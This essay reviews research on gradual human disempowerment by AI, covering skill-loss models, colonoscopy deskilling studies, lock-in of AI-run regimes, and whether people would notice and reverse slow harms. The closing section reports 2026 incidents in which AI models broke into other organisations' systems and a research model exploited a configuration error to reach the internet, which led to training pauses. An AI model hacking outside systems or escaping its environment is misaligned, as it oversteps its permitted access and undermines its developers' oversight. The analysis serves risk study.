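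Early experience with automation might be misleading. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before it is complete. A society that judged automation by its effect on wages would think it was going well until shortly before the collapse.

AI might also worsen existing faults. Some systems already reward harmful behavior, such as making content that exploits people's psychological weaknesses, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

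The three systems may keep one another in check, as when the state regulates the economy or public opinion restrains the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem from one system to another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. People would keep their purchasing power, but they would depend for it on a government that no longer relied on their labor or taxes.

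The paper concludes that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, and that this loss could be "effectively irreversible". In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people might be unable to afford basic necessities even as the economy grew.

### Present influence and permanent loss

Evidence that people are losing influence is not yet evidence that they could never regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as a permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term direction and realistic ways of restoring that influence. They separate present influence from the prospect of permanent loss with two quantities:

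- H_agency(t) is how much effective influence people have at time t, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence.
- Q_agency is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence, given that some specified hazardous process takes place.

A country under foreign occupation might have a very low H but a high Q, if the occupiers are likely to leave. A society about to hand its army to an AI system it can never switch off might have a high H and a low Q. H has no agreed scale, and a single number also doesn't show how influence is divided among people.

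Delegating work to AI does not by itself show that H or Q is low. A city that let AI run its whole water supply would lose very little of its capacity for self-correction if the council could still change the system's instructions and engineers could still operate the pumps by hand.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. The first two mainly measure delegation. The third gives some indication of whether people can still understand and challenge their laws, so it is closer to measuring H, but none of the three measures Q.

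The paper's best argument for a low Q is that AI would remove a limit on how long bad systems can last. Regimes that failed to meet basic human needs have eventually collapsed, because they relied on the people they were failing. A regime whose workers and soldiers were machines could survive. It might also predict and prevent protests, which would rule out revolution as a last resort. And people might not recognise some kinds of harm.

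These are reasons to expect recovery to be difficult, but the paper doesn't identify a point at which it becomes impossible. It treats the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" as an open research question, and says that people can still intervene today.

The claim that losses reinforce one another doesn't show that they are permanent either. If the economy, culture and state influence one another whether or not this serves human interests, as the paper argues, a recovery in one could also spread to the others. Voters who regained control of their government could use it to regain some control of the economy. Something else must make recovery harder than decline. In the paper, that is mostly competition, because a country that put people back in charge would fall behind countries that didn't.

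The chance of ever restoring human influence depends heavily on whether recovery gets harder over time. Suppose an attempt has a 24% chance of success. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. But if each failure halves the chance of the next attempt, the chance of ever succeeding is only about 41%, even with unlimited attempts. Human influence is equally low at the start of both examples, so to show that a loss is effectively irreversible, one would need evidence that failed attempts make later ones much less likely to succeed. Failures might have this effect if they led to tighter surveillance, but people can also learn from them.

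*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people will understand this risk much better once it starts to appear, and that they could use powerful AI to help them respond. If everyone were losing influence, everyone would have a very strong incentive to stop it. This is a good reason to doubt that people would fail to notice or agree. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would lose the authority and means to respond, because people can badly want to change something they no longer control.

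### Whether personal AI representatives would prevent it

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection in an online discussion with several of the paper's authors. If developers learn to build AI systems that reliably do what a particular person wants, at little extra cost, everyone could have an AI representative. Greenblatt doubts that gradual disempowerment would be existential in that case.

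Representatives could warn people that a proposed arrangement would cause them to lose influence. Shareholders, board members and politicians all want to keep their power, so he expects them to act on such warnings without having to coordinate. A representative could also gain wealth for its owner using any strategy an independent AI might use. People who saved as much as the independent AI systems did would therefore keep roughly their initial share of influence.

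David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed. He accepted that reliable AI might be enough, but he thinks even perfectly loyal representatives might not solve collective action problems, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to commit themselves to threats before the others could. A weaker state might refuse to share power because it expected to lose out eventually anyway. Duvenaud is "not certain" which would happen. He considers the central question to be whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

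He also offers an analogy in which monkeys own a valuable forest beside a human city, and some of the monkeys have loyal human representatives. The representatives can't always earn as much as people who work for themselves, so they gradually become a small and powerless group. Taxes and rising bids for the land eventually force even monkeys with investments to sell, and rent then bankrupts them.

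The analogy assumes that representing monkeys puts a person at a lasting disadvantage. Greenblatt denies the equivalent for AI. Another participant in the discussion defended it with two competing teams. One asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other asks for the same on condition that its human members stay in charge. The participant expected the first team to win. Greenblatt replied that the second team's AI could pursue power in exactly the same way and let people decide later how to use it. Keeping people alive would be a small expense, since he puts the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of world output. (A third participant objected that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would cost far more.)

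Greenblatt also considered the case where developers have not yet learned to make AI reliable. In his example, a cautious company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind a reckless rival to three months ahead. It spends one month on safety, so it stays in front only if it began more than a month ahead, which is a one-in-three chance. If the safety work succeeds half the time, the company has a one-in-six chance of both winning and keeping people in control. That is much worse than the even chance of winning it would have had without the delay, but this reduction happens only once.

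A small but continuing disadvantage from human control could do more damage than a large temporary one. Suppose that people and independent AI systems start with equal wealth, and that people's wealth grows by 9% a year while the AI systems' grows by 10%. People's wealth halves relative to the AI systems' about every 76 years, and people's share of the total falls below 10% after about 240 years. If people instead lost half their wealth once, and their wealth then grew at the same rate as the AI systems', they would keep a third of the total indefinitely. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about which kind of disadvantage to expect.

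A defender of the paper also replied that most AI systems will serve institutions rather than individuals. Even a chief executive or prime minister often does what the institution requires. Greenblatt thought the people who run institutions would notice and refuse an arrangement that threatened their own power.

He conceded that influence might end up divided very unequally, and he worries about small groups using AI to seize power. Such inequality matters more for self-correction than for disempowerment. If a few hundred people owned almost everything and their representatives served them perfectly, humans would still direct civilization, but everyone else might be unable to remove those few, even by revolution. Representatives could therefore prevent disempowerment without preserving the ability to remove rulers, which Popper wanted to protect.

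### Three counterexamples

If losing the capacity for self-correction is itself an existential catastrophe, it should be one no matter how the future turns out. The following cases test that claim.

If people created a just and happy society and then made its institutions permanent, they would lose the capacity for self-correction, but their future might still be worth 90% of what it could have been. Calling this an existential catastrophe seems wrong.

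In practice, nobody could be sure that the order was good. Many lawmakers in 1700 would have permanently locked in laws that allowed slavery. Suppose a society that can still correct itself has a future worth 100. If the order is made permanent, there is a 40% chance that it is as good as it looks and the future is worth 90, and a 60% chance that it contains a serious flaw that people can no longer fix and the future is worth 20. The expected value is then 48, so making the order permanent destroys 52% of the future's expected value, which counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss. The loss is smaller when a serious flaw is less likely, and would be only 17% if people could be 90% sure that the order was good.

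Making some rules permanent can even protect self-correction. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy, so an elected majority can't amend it to end elections.

A society could keep its capacity for self-correction and never use it. Suppose it has free elections, an honest press and skilled officials, but each generation gives a little more control of its resources to AI systems that do nothing worthwhile with them. Any generation could stop this, but none does, and eventually almost nothing of value remains. Under the self-correction criterion, this is not a catastrophe as long as people can still stop, even though the outcome is as bad as under an inescapable tyranny.

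The people in this society never agree that they are making a mistake, but that need not mean they lack part of the capacity for self-correction. If every failure to agree counted as incapacity, any bad choice that people stick to would show that they couldn't have chosen otherwise. It seems better to ask what they would do if they understood the consequences. If they would change course, they lack the ability to notice the error, and if they would carry on, they have the capacity but are using it badly.

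Some societies may not use their capacity for self-correction simply because nothing has gone wrong. Disuse is harmless at first, but skills and institutions that nobody uses may not work when people need them.

If a worldwide regime made it impossible for society to correct itself for three hundred years, but people overthrew it after its surveillance system broke down by accident, this would not be permanent disempowerment by Sienicki and Sienicki's definition. Under that definition, an interruption of control that ends does not count, however long it lasts.

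The people in this case recovered by luck, without the capacity to correct their situation, so a society that loses this capacity may still recover. A single country can also recover with outside help, as when foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany. After a worldwide loss there would be no outsiders, so people would have to wait for an accident or for the regime to make a mistake.

The longer a society goes without being able to correct its errors, the more likely it is to make one that is permanently disastrous. If the chance of such an error is 0.1% each year, the risk over three hundred years is about 26%. A temporary loss of self-correction can therefore cause a permanent loss of something else.

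These cases suggest that losing self-correction is usually a cause of existential catastrophe, because it lets other errors persist. It would be a catastrophe in itself mainly for someone who thinks most of the future's value depends on people governing themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that calling disempowerment existential involves value judgments, including about whose influence matters.

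### Verdicts on Cases A and B

Case A, the two-century decline with a full recovery, is not existential under the self-correction criterion. If people repaired their institutions themselves, they had kept the capacity for self-correction, however weak it became. If an accident saved them, they may have lost that capacity, but only temporarily. Case A is not existential under the collapse criterion either, since everything eventually recovers. It can still be existential under the expected-value criterion, which also depends on how likely the recovery was.

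In Case B, people prosper but can never again change what their AI-run institutions do. This clearly meets Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment, leaving aside whether it destroys most of humanity's potential. It does not meet the collapse criterion, because production and technology are intact. Whether it counts as an existential catastrophe under the expected-value criterion depends on how good the future would be without human control.

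A risk estimate can also miss Case B if it includes only disasters from which people fail to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore add the probability of an existential outcome without any civilization-scale catastrophe. For example, a civilization-scale catastrophe with a 10% chance of happening and a 20% chance of then becoming existential would contribute 2% to the total risk. A 3% chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe would raise the total to 5%, with most of it coming from futures that might look prosperous.

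Whether Case B involves a loss of self-correction depends on who does the correcting. The AI systems might detect and fix errors faster than any parliament could, in which case civilization as a whole would still correct itself, although its people could not. That would be reassuring only if the systems treated as errors the things that people would object to. If their criteria for errors drifted away from what people cared about, the systems could get better at correcting the wrong things, and people would have no way to stop them.

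## What could make a loss permanent

A society may fail to regain a lost skill or institution because it is recovering very slowly, because something keeps destroying whatever people rebuild, or because too little remains to rebuild from. These situations could look alike for decades, but some are much more likely to last than others.

### A model of regrowth

Let x be the share of a capacity that remains after a decline. The capacity could be, for example, the number of people who can run a power grid without AI. Suppose that x regrows each year by

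r·x·(1 − x)

where r is 5%. Growth depends on x because people learn mainly from those who already have the skill, so a hundred engineers can train more newcomers than ten can. It slows as x approaches 1, when little is left to regain. The time until half the capacity has returned is ln((1 − x)/x)/r, which gives the following results:

| Share remaining | Years until half has returned |
|---|---|
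| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 92 |
| 0.01% | 184 |

Each tenfold reduction in what remains of a capacity adds only about 46 years to its recovery. Losing 99.99% instead of 90% is therefore much worse for the next few generations, but it doesn't prevent recovery. The 5% annual growth rate is only an illustration. At 1%, every recovery would take five times as long, and the longest would take about 920 years.

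A continuing pressure, such as employers replacing retiring engineers with AI, might also destroy a fraction δ of the remaining capacity each year. If δ is less than r, the capacity settles at 1 − δ/r of its old level. With r at 5%, that is 60% when δ is 2% and 20% when δ is 4%. If δ is at least r, the capacity shrinks towards zero.

But this holds only while the pressure lasts. If δ is 7% for a century, capacity falls from full to about 4%. If the pressure then stops, capacity recovers to half its full level within another 62 years.

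In the model, any remnant can regrow, however small, which is unrealistic. After a thousand years at 7%, a profession that once had a million members would have less than a thousandth of a member, and the formula would still predict a recovery. Real capacities need some minimum scale. A language dies if it has only one speaker, and a computer chip factory needs suppliers and customers.

To include a minimum scale m, we can change the growth formula to r·(1 − x)·(x − m). If m is 5%, a capacity that has fallen to 6% returns to half its old level in about 93 years, while one that has fallen to 4% disappears in about 33. A temporary pressure can now cause a permanent loss. The century of pressure at 7% would push the capacity below the minimum, so it would not recover after the pressure ended.

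Even then, the capacity is lost forever only if every way of restoring it also fails. Foreign teachers could bring it back above the minimum, and so could people who learned the skill from books or rediscovered it.

### Skills that people delegate to AI

A more detailed model comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They want to explain how people could lose skills by delegating tasks to AI, and why the loss might be irreversible. In slightly simplified notation, their equations are

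dH/dt = a(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

dD/dt = g(K − H)D(1 − D) + sD²(1 − D)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- H is human capability, from 0 to 1.
- D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI.
- K is the AI's capability.
- a and b are the speeds at which people learn and forget.
- ε is a small allowance, set at 0.01, for relearning a skill from nothing through education.
- g is how strongly people respond when AI is better than they are, and s is the social pressure to delegate when others do.

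In the first equation, people gain skill from the tasks they still do and lose it in proportion to what they delegate. If they delegate nothing, this equation is almost the same as the simple regrowth model. In the second, people delegate more when AI outperforms them or when others delegate. Skill loss and delegation reinforce each other, because people who delegate a task get worse at it, which makes the AI look better by comparison.

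The equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skill left. For K below 1, either outcome can happen, depending on where people start.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps at 50 levels of AI capability (K) to find out how good AI must be to cause a collapse in skill. The people's average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it was about 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They call the point of steepest decline K* and put it at roughly 0.85. When they varied the other assumptions, K* stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92.

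In the equations, full skill remains stable until K reaches 1, so there is no threshold at 0.85. Random variation in the simulation pushes some people into dependence earlier. The simulated people also start with a capability of about 0.8, so K* may partly reflect that choice.

The evidence for the model is mostly about decline. Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget from four published results:

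| Skill | Decline | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Exams without AI, after studying with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions |
| Finding growths during colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks |
| Spatial memory of people who use satellite navigation | 30% | 3 years |
| Awareness tasks among airline pilots | 38% | 20 years |

Park and colleagues had one result for each skill, so they could always choose a forgetting rate that fitted it exactly, and the fits don't test the model. A more demanding comparison used mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With internet adoption used as a measure of delegation, the model accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores with only three adjustable numbers. But internet adoption is a crude measure of how much mathematics people delegate, and Park and colleagues accept that the data can't establish what caused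 the decline. They also say that current evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the predicted thresholds, and that K* is a hypothesis.

### Whether recovery would take centuries

Park and colleagues claim that a society which delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. But they give two different figures for the time needed to regain half of a completely lost capability, about 2,000 time units in one passage and 77.8 in another, for what seems to be the same case.

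Solving the first equation with the standard values and no delegation gives a recovery time of about 92 units from zero capability, or about 78 from a capability of 1%. The figure of 2,000 comes from assuming that learning continues at its slow initial pace until people have regained everything, but in the model learning speeds up as more people regain the skill.

The time unit also matters. The forgetting rate for colonoscopy is weekly, and 92 weeks is less than two years. The PISA scores suggest much slower learning. If the rates fitted to them are yearly, regaining half of a completely lost capability would take about 350 years. But at the forgetting rate from the same data, a decade of total delegation would destroy only about 4% of the capability. Recovery from a decade of delegation would take centuries only if a skill combined the doctors' rapid forgetting with the school systems'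 slow learning, and nothing in the paper shows that any skill does.

In this model, the loss is irreversible only if ε is zero and none of the skill remains. Capability regrows from any positive level once people stop delegating, so falling below a minimum scale does not make the loss permanent. The paper says at one point that removing AI completely could not restore a capability that had nearly vanished, but its equations imply that removing AI would restore it after a delay.

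The loss lasts because people who delegate everything get no practice and learn nothing, and under the second equation, they have no reason to stop delegating as long as AI is better than they are. The permanence of the loss therefore depends on an assumption about what people will choose. Chess is a counterexample, because people still learn the game for enjoyment or competition even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. Few people feel the same about auditing accounts or operating a power station, so the assumption may be more realistic for the skills that a society needs to govern itself.

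Requiring people to practise would weaken the pressure. In the simulation with K at 0.9, average capability was about 0.16 with no rule, 0.31 when people had to do 20% of tasks themselves, and 0.53 when they had to do 40%. Park and colleagues emphasise that the 20% rule preserves 92% more capability than no rule, but it still leaves less than a third of full capability.

Delegation can also free time for other skills. When Park and colleagues added a second skill, people who spent the freed time on it ended up slightly more capable overall if AI was good at only one of the two, but people lost both skills if AI was good at both.

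### When rebuilding costs too much to choose

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a loss that people could reverse but would not choose to. The scenario is set after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. AI systems that compete for attention make dramatic problems more prominent than slow ones, so governments devote their money and experts to crises and neglect prevention. Human deliberation comes to seem slow and expensive, so officials delegate more to AI until nobody has the expertise to challenge its decisions.

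Sahoo proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which normal institutional processes can't restore what people have lost. Rebuilding human expertise would then require so much money for so long that no institution would rationally pay for it with AI available.

The model behind this claim follows C, the capacity of institutions to contest and change the AI's recommendations:

C next year = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

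D is the share of decisions that people delegate, and U is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. If people delegate every decision and the capacity goes unused, it falls by 17% a year, leaving about 6% after 15 years and 2% after 20. Sahoo expects institutions to reach the threshold after 15 to 20 years under these rates, and after 8 to 50 years under others. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions would delay this to between 25 and 35 years.

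Sahoo regards it as a sign of robustness that institutions reach the threshold in every scenario. But the equation contains no regrowth, so capacity can only stay level or fall. If delegation continues, it will eventually drop below any threshold one cares to choose. This can't show that people would be unable to rebuild, because the equation leaves rebuilding out. (One of the paper's graphs does describe capacity recovering under the most ambitious reforms, but the published equation could not produce that result.)

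The case for irreversibility therefore rests on the economic argument that governments could still train officials and investigators but would always prefer to spend the money elsewhere. If they prefer this because they undervalue human expertise, a scandal or an election might change their minds. Pressure from competition between countries would be harder to escape, although an agreement among them could remove it.

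As evidence, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention, which includes research and preparedness, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. It never returned to its old level, even though the economy recovered from the 2008 financial crisis within a few years. Sahoo also reports that prevention fell from about 86% of all federal spending to 52%, which can't be right because total spending was nearly $3 trillion in 2007. The percentages may refer only to the two categories Sahoo compares, prevention and crisis response.

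Even if the dollar figures are correct, they show only that the loss lasted 17 years, not that it is irreversible. Congress could restore the money in a single budget. Rebuilding the teams it once paid for would take longer, but the spending figures don't show how much longer.

### Evidence on skill loss and recovery

Both models require an estimate of how quickly people regain skills after they stop relying on AI. Research so far has mostly been on whether people lose skills at all.

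The best-known field study is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspicious spots on the screen and was on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after.

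The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

There are several reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Their patients were not assigned at random to the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out in its 2026 review of the evidence that neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of examinations had nearly doubled, which might have left doctors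 tired or rushed. However, Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase in examinations mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed capacity, so the doctors' total workload may have grown less than that.

Osmani also wondered whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, or had merely changed their habits. This matters for permanence because a doctor might drop a bad habit within days of losing access to AI. The study couldn't test this because the centres kept using AI on other days, so nobody measured how the doctors performed once it was gone.

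A Norwegian trial did remove the AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using it. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
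| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.76 to 1.12 times their earlier level (95% confidence interval). In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. The two studies measured different outcomes, but a lasting effect as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in Norway.

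Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. Both studies are consistent with that, but also with the possibility that the Norwegian doctors never lost any skill. The trial didn't record how well they worked without AI during the AI period, so it can't show a fall followed by a recovery.

Evidence from other tasks is also thin. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. But the participants chose whether to ask, and those who did may have learned more slowly anyway. Sánchez's review of research on AI in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), concludes that the research does not establish how large or lasting such skill losses are.

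*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a clearer way to measure deskilling, by comparing people's unaided decisions after repeated use of AI with the decisions they would have made if they had never used it. Measuring recovery would require repeating the comparison after months of ordinary practice, which none of these studies did.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, says the remedy for people who have lost a skill is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. That is simple in principle, but it doesn't help people who never learned the skill. If hospitals stopped training doctors to work without AI, the profession could lose the ability within about 40 years as older doctors retired, even if no doctor forgot anything. Recovery would then depend on whether the hospitals had kept enough teachers, or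 at least recordings and textbooks. We can't learn much about this kind of loss from experiments that last a few months.

### How entrenched rule might last

The pressures described so far come from habit, cost or competition, and nobody needs to intend them. A regime can also prevent recovery deliberately, by arresting reformers or banning the study of subjects that would help people resist. A society can start to recover when such a regime ends, unless the society has fallen below some minimum scale by then. Permanence therefore depends largely on whether AI could prevent the events that usually end regimes.

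**Death of rulers.** In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was a major weakness of the twentieth century's totalitarian regimes. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors relaxed the system. Caplan thought life-extension technology could remove this weakness. AI could also remove it, since a ruler might leave instructions for AI systems to carry out indefinitely.

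Instructions can't cover everything, though, and systems would have to interpret them in situations the ruler never imagined. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), suggests that an institution could keep detailed digital copies of human minds, or AI systems that understood the founders' values, and consult them whenever the meaning was in doubt. Nobody can yet copy a human mind, and even a perfect copy might be so shocked by the world it woke up in that it changed its views.

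A regime's AI soldiers and police might never refuse orders, though human ones can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume for their argument that developers can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. Otherwise, the systems could turn on the regime. Even if developers can do this, the regime has to trust whoever trains the systems, because an engineer could secretly make them loyal to someone else. Identical AI guards also share the same flaws, so a trick that worked on one would probably work on all of them, whereas a human army is less reliable but rarely fails everywhere at once.

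**Lost knowledge.** Institutions drift because people forget or reinterpret what the founders wanted. Digital records can last far longer than memories. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its rules, each with a 1% chance of being corrupted in any year, and corrects them all to match the majority at the end of each year. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority is about 0.001%. The same method could protect the AI systems that apply the rules, and the institution could use a backup to restore any that had drifted.

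The calculation assumes that errors are independent. It would not hold if a hacker altered every copy at once, or if the original rules contained a mistake, which the institution would then preserve perfectly. The second case resembles the "value lock-in" Sahoo fears, where governments build the values of the 2020s into AI systems and people in 2050 can no longer correct what those values left out.

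**Outside rivals.** Caplan thought that freer and richer neighbours weakened totalitarian regimes from within by their example, even without invading. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so he considered it especially dangerous. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of one arising within the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand.

Even with AI, a regime would still have to conquer its rivals or reach an agreement with them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create an AGI-based institution that could defend itself, the institution could pursue its aims for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They don't say that such an agreement is likely.

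### Why removing some causes is not enough

A regime that removes most of the causes of its downfall can still be far from permanent. If the death of rulers, disloyal staff, lost knowledge and outside rivals each had a 0.5% chance of ending a regime in any year, it would last about 50 years on average. If AI removed all of these causes except outside rivals, the average would rise to 200 years, but the chance of surviving for a thousand would still be below 1%. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would need a total risk of less than one in a million each year.

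The main reason to doubt lock-in is that no government in history has been anywhere near that safe. The counterargument is that past governments all relied on people, who die and forget, so their record reveals little about a government that didn't rely on people. Both points seem right. The record can't rule out extreme stability, but anyone who predicts it has to show that every significant risk would disappear, including risks nobody has listed.

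In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill defends a weaker claim, that early events could permanently change the chances of different futures even if no regime lasts forever. He argues that AI-run institutions and much longer lives could slow political change, and that people might design their successors to share their values. New technology has also upset many old orders, and that source of upheaval would end if people eventually ran out of useful things to discover. If settled star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever first controls them might keep them indefinitely. Such changes could be permanent but still reduce the future's expected value too little to count as existential.

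The arguments about lock-in apply most directly to regimes with someone in charge. In gradual disempowerment, competition could sustain the pressure without any ruler, so no death or mutiny would end it. It could end if the competitors agreed to stop or if one of them defeated the rest. But a power strong enough to stop the competition everywhere would no longer have outside rivals, which could make its own rule more likely to become permanent.

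## Whether slow harms usually leave a way back

A loss of skills or institutions becomes permanent only if nobody stops it in time, and slow harm seems to leave plenty of time. People can do nothing about an asteroid once it has hit, but a society whose courts and schools decay over fifty years has fifty years in which to repair them. This suggests an argument for optimism about slow pathways, with three premises:

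- **Visibility.** Slow harm becomes visible before it becomes irreversible.
- **Response.** People respond to harm they can see.
- **Effectiveness.** The response still works when it comes.

If all three premises hold for most slow harms, then society can recover from most of them. But any one premise can fail while the other two hold. For example, people might fully understand a decline and do nothing, or do all they can to stop it and fail.

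### Whether people notice in time

The main objection to the visibility premise is that diffuse harm is hard to recognise. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* illustrates this with a person who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read any one of them alone would find nothing wrong with it. Over many conversations, though, the person may find it increasingly hard to consider other explanations.

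The paper gives three reasons why people overlook such harm. No single moment draws attention to it. Its cause is unclear, because the assistant may have contributed to the person's isolation, or isolation may have led the person to the assistant. It is also hard to measure, since researchers have to choose an outcome, a period and a comparison, and an average can hide a minority who are badly affected. The paper calls the resulting mistake "trajectory neglect". One example is concluding that a system is safe for years of use because a sample of its answers looked acceptable. These are reasons to investigate such harms, but the paper doesn't claim to show that they are happening.

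Finding the cause is even harder when the harm is to a whole society. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) reports that trust in parliaments and governments has been falling around the world for decades. If it keeps falling through the 2030s, some people will blame AI and others will say the old trend has continued.

When a harm reaches everyone, there is also no unharmed group to compare the victims with. In the 1960s, the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people in industrial countries carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. Experts had mistaken typical levels for natural ones because nearly everyone they could test had been exposed. If almost every student learns with AI, it may be just as hard to find out how well students would reason without it.

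Patterson's work also supports a reply to the objection. He found evidence of natural lead levels in places such as old polar ice, and his conclusion eventually prevailed. A harm that is hard to measure can still be detected, though it takes more work. Researchers can follow the same people for years and record how well people do things now, before AI use becomes universal. Statistical warning signs of growing fragility might also help, if they prove reliable.

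This is a good reason to expect people to notice eventually. But the visibility premise also requires that they notice before the loss is irreversible, and that at least some of them can act or convince those who can.

### Whether people respond

Jedlička, who faults the gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance, best supports the response premise. Disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised protest. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. People have already gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more resistance, partly because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able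 to organise.

He also thinks people may respond before the harm arrives. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which expectations of extremely powerful AI change society enough to redirect AI's development, whether or not such AI ever appears. He compares this to a bank run, in which a rumour that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money, which makes it fail. A prediction about AI could instead alarm people into preventing what it predicts. If so, the visibility premise matters less than it seemed to, because people can respond to a forecast before there is evidence of damage.

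Jedlička's criticism is fairer to some of its targets than to others. He says that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The clearest example he quotes, a model that assumes "no external disruptions", comes from Ishizaki and Sugiyama, who describe how AI might repeatedly improve itself. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, briefly consider revolt and expect AI-equipped security forces to defeat it. They therefore disagree with Jedlička more about whether resistance would succeed than about whether people would resist.

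His paper gives little support for optimism on that question. He admits that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he describes the outcomes of future upheavals as "indeterminate". A government that suppressed a revolt might emerge stronger, which could delay change for decades or settle a society's path permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias, the error of judging a danger only by those who survived it. His argument gives reason to think that people are likely to respond to slow harm from AI, but not that their response is likely to work.

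People who benefit from a harm can also respond, by defending it. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of AI companies, their employees and everyone else whose living depends on AI. Such a bloc can win even when the public loses more than the bloc gains. If a thousand firms each make $10 million from some use of AI, while a hundred million people each lose $200, the firms gain $10 billion and the public loses $20 billion. But each firm has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will campaign over $200. Some loyalists might have no financial stake, such as people who oppose restrictions on AI companions because they have grown attached to them. However, Jedlička expects others to resent AI that seems to limit their freedom.

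However, people who benefit from a harm may stop defending it when they can make money from a substitute, or when it begins to hurt them too. Company owners and politicians might turn against gradual disempowerment once it threatened their own influence, but perhaps only after years of opposing people who wanted to stop it.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have shown that people can respond quickly when a harm is easy to identify. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Days later, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into three organisations. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early September both companies had paused some of their reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

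Later that month, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's account in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then suspended training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The company said the agents found previously unknown software flaws, which it repaired before resuming training on 1 October, after 11 days.

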